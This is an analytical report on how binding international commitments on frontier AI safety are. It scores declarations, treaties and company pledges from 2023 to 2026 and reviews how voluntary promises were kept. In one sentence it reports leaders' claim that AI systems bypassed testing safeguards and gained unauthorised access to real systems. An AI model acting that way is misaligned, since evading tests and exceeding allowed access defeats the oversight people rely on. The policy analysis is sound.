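# How Binding International Commitments on Frontier AI Safety Should Be

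## What makes an international commitment binding

International commitments on frontier AI safety are promises that governments make to one another about how companies build, test and release frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Governments and AI companies have made many promises about such models, but almost none of them creates a legal duty between states. A promise can be binding in several senses. It can have the force of law, it can be worded exactly enough that someone could break it, and someone other than the parties can have the authority to decide that they have broken it. A promise can have some of these features without the others.

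*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) provides the usual terms for what makes an international commitment binding: obligation, precision and delegation. It treats each as a matter of degree.

Obligation is the degree to which a commitment is legally, not just politically, binding. The strongest obligations are unconditional duties whose wording shows an intent to be bound. For example, the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes an embassy's archives inviolable at any time and in any place. Treaties that states expect one another to drop if interests change are weaker, and duties with conditions or escape clauses are weaker still. The UN climate convention requires its parties to act on greenhouse gases, but only after considering their own national priorities. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events"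 have put its supreme interests at risk. Duties only to try rank lower, such as the duty of International Monetary Fund members to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. Recommendations and guidelines come next, followed by texts whose drafters expressly rule out any legal effect.

Precision is how exactly a rule specifies the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is precise, unlike a ban on reckless driving, though the ban works well enough inside a country, where courts fill in its meaning case by case. There is usually no such court between states, so governments end up interpreting the vague rules that ought to restrain them. With the least precise rules, nobody can tell whether conduct complies. For instance, the labour agreement alongside the North American Free Trade Agreement requires the parties to "provide for high labor standards". Abbott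 and colleagues caution that a precise rule does not always constrain more than a vague one. Drivers who normally do 50 may slow to 40 if the sign reads "drive slowly", but not slow down at all if it reads 55.

Delegation is authority given to a third party to interpret a rule, check compliance, settle disputes or make further rules. For disputes, it ranges from bargaining between the parties, through mediation and arbitration, to courts that issue binding decisions and hear cases brought directly by private individuals. For making and applying rules, it ranges from a forum for negotiation, through bodies that monitor conduct and publish their findings, to bodies that issue binding regulations. *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) distinguishes eight kinds of delegated authority, including adjudication, regulation, monitoring and enforcement, and research and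 advice. These distinctions are useful because a state may be willing to let an international body write reports but not to let it judge anyone.

A capital O, P or D marks a high level of obligation, precision or delegation, a small letter a moderate level, and a dash a low level, though not necessarily none. Hard law is {O,P,D}. Soft law is anything weaker on one or more of the three, so it includes both a treaty full of vague duties and a detailed text with no legal force. A text that lacks only legal force is better called a political commitment, meaning a promise that governments intend to keep but that creates no duty under international law.

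The three properties vary independently, and Abbott and colleagues found real examples of all eight combinations. They list the combinations roughly from most to least legalised but warn against reading the order strictly.

| Form | Existing example |
|---|---|
| {O,P,D} | World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property |
| {O,-,D} | Original competition rules of the European Economic Community |
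| {O,P,-} | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer; US–Soviet arms control treaties |
| {-,P,d} | Agenda 21, adopted at the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development |
| {O,-,-} | Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer |
| {-,-,d} | World Bank; UN specialised agencies |
| {-,P,-} | Helsinki Final Act on security and cooperation in Europe |
| {-,-,-} | Group of Seven |

Sorting this table only by whether agreements are legally binding oddly groups the 1985 Vienna ozone convention, most of whose substantive commitments were general or hortatory, with the WTO's intellectual property rules. It also leaves out how agreements develop. The ozone regime was legally binding from the start, but it moved from {O,-,-} to {O,P,-} two years later, when the Montreal Protocol added exact and elaborate rules.

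### One pledge, hardened a step at a time

Suppose that a group of governments ends a summit with a joint statement that they will test frontier models before release. As it stands, the pledge is {-,-,-}, meaning that it is low on obligation, precision and delegation. It doesn't specify which models count, who runs the tests, what the tests look for, or whether a company may release a model that does badly. A government could let a company test its own model for an afternoon and truthfully say that it had kept the pledge.

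In the next version of the pledge, the governments make the text exact and change nothing else. It covers any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A government institute gets access at least 30 days before the public does, runs a listed set of tests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and publishes the results before release. This is {-,P,-}, still a political commitment, but outsiders can now catch a breach, such as access given less than 30 days before release. The exact text also lets a company avoid the pledge by training a model just below the threshold or using one internally for months without releasing it. The speed-limit problem also arises, because a developer that would have tested broadly may now run only the listed tests. If a government ignores the pledge, the others can complain and apply political pressure, but they have no legal claim.

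If states put the same pledge into a treaty, it becomes a precise legal obligation, but no third party has authority to interpret or enforce it. A text becomes a treaty when the parties intend it to bind them legally, which they show by using the language of duty, ratifying the text and registering it with the United Nations. The states behind the Helsinki Final Act showed the opposite intent by specifying that it could not be registered. According to Abbott and colleagues, significant agreements between states count as legally binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. Governments that want only a political commitment on testing should therefore say so.

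Once the treaty is in force, the parties must perform it in good faith, and under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a failure. A state that breaches the treaty is legally responsible, and an injured state can demand reparation. If that fails, the injured state can take proportionate measures of its own, such as withdrawing equivalent concessions or suspending aid. A government that finds the 30 days inconvenient can no longer object on that ground alone. It has to argue from the treaty's text, its purpose and the exceptions that international law allows, such as necessity and a material change in circumstances.

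According to Abbott and colleagues, only a state injured by a breach may bring a complaint. If a government approves an untested AI model and no harm results, it is hard to say which state has been injured. A testing treaty would therefore probably need a clause that lets any party complain.

The treaty also binds only states, not companies. Courts in some countries apply certain treaties without further legislation, but otherwise each state has to pass a law, or use an existing one, to make its developers hand over their models for testing. If the legislature refuses, the state is in breach, but the company has broken no rule. Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues' *Introduction* to the journal issue that carried the three-property scheme describes a liberal view of international law, in which enforcement is ultimately domestic and international rules work best once they are part of a national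 legal system with independent courts. A commitment about what private firms do depends mostly on that national step.

Under {O,P,-}, nobody is appointed to decide whether a government has kept the treaty. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water has this form, since it is binding and quite precise, with almost no delegation. In the testing example, each government would judge its own compliance. If a small secretariat collected and published the national institutes' reports, the form would be {O,P,d}. If an international body sent its own testers, and a tribunal could rule with binding effect that a government's tests fell short, it would be {O,P,D}. That last step changes the politics more than the others do, because the governments no longer control what their treaty means. A body with legal authority has interests of its own, and companies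 and campaigners will try to influence it.

The steps need not come in this order, and with AI there is a case for leaving precision low. A treaty could require "adequate" testing and empower a technical body to decide, year by year, what is adequate, which would make it {O,-,D}. The European Economic Community's competition rules worked much like this. The drafters banned price-fixing outright because they could foresee it, and wrote a general prohibition on distorting competition to cover what they could not foresee. European courts and regulators turned that prohibition into a rich body of law. Bradley and Kelley note that although precision is a mark of more legalisation, it may also mean less delegation, since an exact text leaves the body less to decide. Without such a body, however, a requirement of "adequate" testing would constrain governments very little, because each would judge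 its own tests adequate.

### Two quarrels with the scheme

Shaffer and Pollack (2010) argue in *Hard vs. Soft Law* that bindingness is a matter of degree for negotiators, who have many ways to make a text bind more or less while they are drafting it. A judge who must decide a case after the event faces a yes-or-no question. Many international lawyers dislike the idea of degrees and hold that a text is either law or not. Jan Klabbers, one of the legal positivists the paper discusses, argues that law cannot be "more or less binding", so the notion of soft law makes no logical sense. Shaffer and Pollack's distinction is sensible, and it favours thinking in degrees when designing a commitment on frontier AI, since that is a task for negotiators.

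*Alternatives to "Legalization"* (Finnemore and Toope, 2001) calls the three-property definition of legalization, based on obligation, precision and delegation, "unnecessarily narrow". It argues that law is a broad social phenomenon whose role in politics depends on legitimacy, custom, how well rules fit existing practice, and whether the people subject to the rules helped make them. For example, a testing treaty that three governments wrote and forty others merely signed could rank high on all three properties and still command little respect. *Response to Finnemore and Toope* (2001) faults the critics for offering no alternative concept that is both broad and coherent, and asks for a research programme to test their empirical claims. The critics are plausibly right that legitimacy affects whether states obey. But drafters can set a treaty's levels of obligation, precision and delegation,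 while they cannot write legitimacy into its text.

### What hard and soft law buy

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two of the five scholars, explained why a government would want the harder version of a pledge by weighing its advantages and disadvantages. Shaffer and Pollack summarise their account along with related work.

Hard law mainly makes commitments more credible. Breaking a legal promise brings heavier sanctions or more damage to a state's reputation than breaking a political one, so other states have more reason to believe it. Domestic legislation adds credibility because people can invoke it against their own government. In the testing example, a government that makes its developers wait 30 days puts them at a disadvantage if a rival government quietly lets its own developers skip the wait, so it will want strong assurance before it agrees. Abbott and Snidal therefore expect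 hard law where the gains from cooperation are large and cheating is tempting and harmful to the other states.

Hard law can also make later bargaining easier. Negotiators cannot foresee every question, such as whether a modified version of an already tested model needs a new test. If a body has authority to interpret and elaborate the rules, the parties do not have to reopen the whole agreement each time a new question arises.

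But governments bargain long and hard over words that will bind them, and the result is difficult to change. Hard law also carries what this literature calls sovereignty costs, the loss of control over matters that a state regards as its own. For example, a state would give up a lot of control if it let foreign inspectors access a model that its own military wants to use. Soft law is quicker and easier to negotiate, leaves states with more control, and lets governments try out a rule and revise it as they learn. Abbott and Snidal expect states to choose it when the parties are many, the facts uncertain, domestic ratification difficult, the subject politically charged, or the gains unevenly spread. They write that soft law is sometimes a step towards harder law, but "often it is preferable on its own terms".

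Exact legal wording can also discourage governments from making a deal at all, a drawback that Goldstein and colleagues take from work on trade. A clear text shows in advance who will gain and who will lose, which gives the prospective losers reason to oppose it. No government will object to a vague promise to test frontier models, but a threshold that covers the models of two countries and not those of a third will cause a dispute.

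Abbott and Snidal's account favors hard law when the temptation to cheat is strong and soft law when the future is uncertain. Both conditions hold for frontier AI, where the temptation to cheat is strong and nobody can be sure which tests will matter in two years. Their account therefore does not settle the choice for the pledge as a whole, and it is more useful when applied to one property at a time. Uncertainty about the right tests is a reason to avoid fixing them in the text, but not a reason to avoid a legal duty to test.

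### Compliance and effectiveness

*Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) distinguishes two often confused senses in which a commitment can work: compliance and effectiveness. Compliance is conduct that matches the rule, whether or not the rule caused it. Effectiveness is the change in conduct or outcomes that the agreement caused.

The depth of an agreement is how far it requires parties to depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow agreement gets a good compliance record with little effort. If every large developer already gives a government institute 30 days to test each new model, a treaty that requires 30 days gets full compliance from its first day and has no effect. A pledge as vague as the summit statement gets a perfect record because it contains nothing definite to violate. A deeper treaty can change behavior even when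 a party breaches it. If the treaty requires 60 days, and a government whose developers used to allow 5 gets them to allow 40, that government is in breach, but the treaty has produced 35 more days of testing. Goldstein and colleagues add that compliance is difficult even to define where no authoritative body exists to interpret a rule and apply it to cases.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left effects out of their definition of legalisation. If "legalised" already meant "obeyed", nobody could ask whether legalisation makes states more likely to obey. Governments comply with rules for many reasons besides legal status, including reciprocity and reputation, so the separate effect of law is hard to isolate. Abbott and colleagues treat it as an open empirical question whether the difference between a treaty and a political commitment changes much in practice, at least where no strong third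 party backs the treaty. But they infer from how carefully states word their agreements that states themselves believe it does.

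## What governments and companies have promised on frontier AI

States word their agreements carefully, so the verbs in a text are good evidence of how far its signatories meant to bind themselves. Treaties usually use "shall" for legal duties. In a political text, "will" and "commit" express a promise that others can later cite against the signatory, while "should" signals only advice. A government that "recognizes" or "encourages" something has promised nothing. Qualifiers matter as much as verbs. If a company promises outside testing "where appropriate", and nobody else may decide what is appropriate, the company alone judges whether it has kept its promise.

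Ten texts and initiatives from the three years to November 2026 contain most of what governments and AI companies have promised internationally about frontier models. The scores below, in the notation of Abbott and colleagues, measure what the signatories of each promised, not how they behaved afterwards.

### Hiroshima, Bletchley and Seoul

The Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023, as part of their Hiroshima process. It lists eleven actions, including testing before release, security for model weights and public reports on a model's limits. The G7 described the code as "voluntary guidance", and its usual verb is "should". The first action is for developers to "take appropriate measures" to identify and reduce risks, while the action on incidents is only to "work towards" sharing information. The G7 governments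 did not commit to making any company follow the code.

Unlike most of the other texts, the code has a reporting scheme, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, has run since February 2025. Companies that choose to take part fill in a questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. This is a modest form of delegation, so the code and its reporting scheme together score {-,-,d}.

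Two days after the G7 published its code, 28 countries, including rivals the United States and China, and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The signatories agree that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They "resolve" to identify shared risks and build national policies, "collaborating as appropriate". They also affirm that developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and "encourage" them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. A government could impose no requirements on its developers without breaching the declaration, which is therefore {-,-,-}.

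The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. They called the commitments voluntary, and companies cannot ordinarily make treaties, so the text creates no legal obligations between states. But its wording is firmer than in either earlier text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. The companies also "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds.

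That is on its face the boldest promise in any of the ten texts, but each company chooses its own thresholds, measures its own model against them and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. If a company sets its limit at "significant" help to a novice who wants to make a pathogen, its own staff decide what counts as significant, and they can revise the framework if a model comes too close. The companies promised to consider outside evaluations and to take advice from their home governments, in both cases only "as appropriate". The promise is still moderately precise, {-,p,-}, because an outsider can check whether a framework exists, was published on time and contains thresholds.

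### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only treaty among the ten that imposes duties on states regarding the risks of AI systems. It opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. States outside Europe can also join the convention, and the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel have signed it.

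Under the convention, each party "shall" adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those measures include testing before first use, "where appropriate". Each party must also assess whether certain uses call for a ban or a moratorium. The convention does not define a frontier model, set a compute threshold or list dangerous capabilities. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon threatens the right to life, so a government could cite the convention as a reason to regulate it. But the convention does not specify which tests to require or which results should stop a release.

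The convention's exemptions exclude much of what matters at the frontier. A party need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", although those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. The treaty does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each state may either apply the convention's rules to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". A model built for an intelligence agency could therefore fall entirely outside the treaty. A commercial model would mostly fall outside it during training, and after release the developer's duties would depend on which option its government had chosen.

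The parties report to a conference of their own representatives and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, with no third party to judge them. The convention's score is {o,-,-}. Abbott and colleagues gave the 1985 ozone convention a capital O, although most of its duties were also general. The AI convention gets a lowercase o because of its security exemption and the freedom states have over private firms, which develop frontier models.

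The convention also needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect a little over three months after the fifth. According to the Council of Europe (2026), the EU ratified on 15 May 2026 and Albania became the 21st signatory a month later. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, in a version that includes Albania's signature, shows no date of entry into force for the EU. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, wrote in late August that nobody had ratified. Although he missed the EU, a count that low makes it very unlikely that the treaty had the five ratifications it needed by the end of August to be in force in early December. The EU already had its own AI Act, so ratifying probably required little change from it, which makes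 the treaty shallow, in the terms used earlier, for the one party known to have ratified it.

### The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

Governments addressed frontier models again, in plainer language than before, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It appeared on 21 September with 22 signatories from 20 states and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The signatories wrote that AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

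The leaders did not place the duty implied by that "must" on anyone in particular. Instead, they "call for" action from three groups. They want companies to develop safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, but no leader promised to pass a law requiring such testing. They want governments to "further develop and coordinate" common standards and to share reports of serious incidents. And they want UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. This is the most ambitious delegation in any of the ten texts, but the signatories committed only to the idea of exploring it. The Call scores {-,-,-}.

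Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced a longer text. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states as signatories (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). A press report, Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), counts six states and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adding the Japanese firm Sakana AI. It also reports that neither the United States nor China signed, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, and that Google and Meta, which had both signed in Seoul, did not sign either.

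The Paris text uses the word "commit" often, but some of its promises are much firmer than others. In the firmest, developers "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms" that can stop a model, including during training and internal use. This promise is not qualified by "where appropriate", but it covers only operations within a developer's control, which excludes copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded and run. Developers also commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and governments commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

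Qualifiers weaken the commitment to outside evaluation. In one passage, the signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards and to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". In their own list, the developers promise only to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under this wording, a company that already lets outsiders test its models for a week can continue to do only that.

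The promise of strict compliance also commits companies to less than the word "strict" suggests, because it applies only to standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Companies already have to follow a standard that an authority has turned into law, and they have nothing to comply with if no authority has set or recognised one. The promise adds something only when a government has endorsed a voluntary standard without enacting it.

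On incidents, the signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Policymakers "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage. They also recognise that an existing international network on AI measurement and evaluation can help make test results comparable, but they give it no new authority. The text has no deadlines, no list of tests and no shared limit on risk. The shutdown promise could justify a small p, but most of the rest is too vague for an outsider to identify a breach, so Paris scores {-,-,-}.

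### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Neither the United States nor China signed in Paris, so their promises to each other matter more than the short text suggests. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that its purpose was "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and that the next exchange was due by November. The two countries also agreed on a communication channel for incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes the channel to both governments, so the claim does not rest on the American account alone.

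The White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what notifications each side would give the other. If an American company's AI agent broke into a server in Shanghai, it is not publicly known whether Washington would have to report it, how soon, or in what detail. The AI channel so far has no rule about when to use it. The United States and the Soviet Union were far more exact in 1971, when they accepted a legal duty to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

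Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also set a limit on the talks, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account includes no joint pledge on AI.

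The next day, Bessent described a more definite agreement. In a television interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, he said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This would be considerably broader than the 2024 statement by President Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. How much broader is uncertain, because Bessent referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to "major" military operations. A drone that picks its own target might fall under the first description but not the second. The pledge also concerns how armed forces use AI and does not limit how companies train, test or release models. The dialogue, the channel and the Shenzhen pledge together score {-,-,-}.

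### The United Nations and the Shanghai organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly settled the terms of two new bodies, both limited to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel, made up of forty experts, produces an annual summary of evidence that is meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss the subject, held its first session in July 2026. States have delegated to the panel what Bradley and Kelley would class as research and advice, so the pair scores {-,-,d}. Neither body can require anything of a government or a developer. Magliveras wrote in August 2026 that these UN initiatives "cannot lead to hard law AI regulation" and that nobody at the UN was discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

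In November, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres urged UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He cannot impose that deadline, and a "framework" need not be a treaty. The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urged governments and investors to spend more on AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. As promises, both Guterres's call and the summit's are {-,-,-}.

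China has meanwhile founded an organisation by treaty, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, which brings the total to 37. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa have signed both Chinese and Western texts, the WAICO agreement in July and the Call for Control in September.

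The agreement seems to impose no safety duty. Nothing in Magliveras's article-by-article account obliges a government to test a model, restrict one or report an accident. Safety appears there as one of the organisation's four purposes, to "collectively address AI risks, challenges and impacts". The functions meant to serve those purposes cover only civilian AI and include matching supply with demand among members, building AI capacity, encouraging open-source development, and aligning national strategies, rules and technical standards. The concrete obligation he singles out is that members pay their annual contributions, and a member can leave on a year's notice.

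WAICO could still become important for safety, because its Council can adopt decisions by a two-thirds vote when consensus fails. Magliveras suggests that it might produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty. That seems to overstate its powers, since the functions he lists are to "align and coordinate" rules and to "build policy consensus", which suggest persuasion rather than binding authority. For now WAICO is {-,-,d}, which is how Abbott and colleagues classified the World Bank and the UN's specialised agencies, which also rest on treaties.

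### Where the legal force is

| Text or initiative | Who made the promises | Score | What it requires on frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code and OECD reporting (2023, 2025) | G7 as author; companies that choose to take part | {-,-,d} | Advice to developers; published self-reports |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 states and the EU, including the US and China | {-,-,-} | Nothing specific |
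| Seoul commitments (2024) | 16 companies at first | {-,p,-} | Published frameworks; no deployment above a company's own thresholds |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | 21 signatories by June 2026; EU ratified | {o,-,-} | General duty to manage risks, with wide exemptions |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | UN members | {-,-,d} | Nothing; evidence and discussion |
| WAICO agreement (July 2026) | 37 states by the end of July | {-,-,d} | Nothing specific |
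| Call for Control (September 2026) | Leaders from 20 states and the European Commission | {-,-,-} | Nothing; appeals to companies and states |
| US–China dialogue, channel and Shenzhen pledge (September–November 2026) | US and China | {-,-,-} | Talks; a channel for undefined incidents |
| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | 9 states, 9 companies | {-,-,-} | Shutdown mechanisms and disclosure; outside evaluation "where appropriate" |
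| Bridgetown calls (November 2026) | Guterres and summit participants | {-,-,-} | Nothing; a proposed one-year deadline |

Two of the ten texts are treaties. The Council of Europe convention covers frontier models only through general duties, and by the summer of 2026 too few parties had ratified it for it to take effect. The WAICO agreement needs just three ratifications to take effect, but it only creates an organisation. So under these texts, almost certainly no government yet owes another a legal duty about how its companies test, secure or release frontier models.

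The binding rules on developers come from national law and the EU. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their systemic risks, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in that group. The EU could write such a rule because its members already share a legislature and a court.

The treaties and the UN bodies also leave out most military AI, while the Shenzhen pledge, as Bessent described it, covers only military AI. A hospital and an army can use the same frontier model, so which promises apply may depend on who the customer is.

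Precision is the rarest of the three properties in government promises. The table's only p belongs to a text that companies signed. No government text among the ten specifies which tests a developer must run, what result should stop a release or how quickly anyone must report an accident. Delegation is more common, with three small letters, but the bodies involved only publish, advise or coordinate, and none of them may inspect a model or rule that a signatory has broken a commitment. Adding legal force to the existing wording would therefore achieve little. If the Paris signatories turned their declaration into a treaty and changed "commit" to "shall" throughout, developers would have a legal duty to support outside evaluation where appropriate, but they could still argue that it was not yet appropriate.

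## How voluntary AI safety promises have been kept

The international texts leave it mostly to companies to act, so the best evidence of how well non-binding commitments work in this field is what companies did after making them. In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House about testing, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises had no legal force, and the companies meant them to last only until regulation of the same issues took effect.

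### The White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked the public record of all 16 companies. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company got a point only if it had published enough by the end of 2024 to show it had done what the indicator describes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

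The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The companies that signed first also scored higher than those that signed later, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices fitted the promises better. If so, companies promised what they already meant to do, and this selection effect makes the promises look more effective than they were.

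Companies scored highest on their promise to mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them, averaging 92%. That average is inflated because companies that make no such models received full marks, while the eight that do averaged 84%. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they have to do that anyway to sell them.

The worst-kept promise was to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, but that cannot be right, because with eleven zeros and no company above two-thirds, the average could not exceed 21%.) The promise to reward outsiders who report flaws was the next worst kept, with an average of 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show they had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.

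A company scored zero on a promise when the researchers found no public evidence that it had kept it, so a zero does not show that the promise was broken. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some of the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. Wording such as "advancing privacy" is so loose that it is hard to say what the right score would be. The White House had set up no way to monitor the promises, so a university team had to piece together from company websites information that a small secretariat could have requested directly.

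### Seoul's deadline and the Gemini dispute

The Seoul commitments were more definite, with safety frameworks due by the French summit in February 2025. That deadline had some effect. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Peter Wildeford wrote at the summit, lists seven companies that had just issued or updated a document. But The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks the commitments, found that ten of the 16 original signatories had missed at least one part of the promise. It gave six of them an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites the same tracker as showing that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, so about ten had at least partly met them on time.

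METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that by December 2025, 20 companies had signed and 12 had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developers Zhipu, 01.AI and Minimax. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices. In mid-2026, about 16 months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had still not published a full framework.

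Some of the published frameworks also lacked the thresholds and stopping conditions that the Seoul commitments called for. By METR's count, nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds and nine gave conditions for halting deployment, while Cohere's and Nvidia's contained neither.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria go well beyond what the companies promised in Seoul, and a company's practice can be stronger or weaker than its document. But a framework that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would get 54%, three times the median, so the companies could feasibly have made much stronger commitments. Every company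 scored below 25% on stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept.

The best-documented dispute over the Seoul text concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Signatories had promised to publish their models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to disclose how outsiders such as governments took part in testing. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. According to TIME, it published a short account 22 days later and a 17-page document with test results on 28 April, which mentioned outside testers without naming them. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust". Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It confirmed that it had not given the model to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier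 models, until after the release.

Google explained the delay by saying that the release was "experimental" and that a report would come with the finished product. By then it had given the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, which is deployment on any ordinary reading. The complaint about late outside testing is weaker, because the Seoul text calls for independent evaluators only as appropriate. Most of the letter's demands were for specifics: a definition of deployment, a timetable for reports, and the names of outside testers with the dates of their tests.

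Other companies also took advantage of undefined terms. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model". Nobody had the authority to rule that either company was wrong.

### Promises rewritten under competition

In the newest independent scoring, the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts graded by their own standards, not by what each company had promised (DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments), and the institute is an advocacy group that called for a pause in 2023. The index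 also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came too close to their limits, which is more relevant than the grades to whether promises last.

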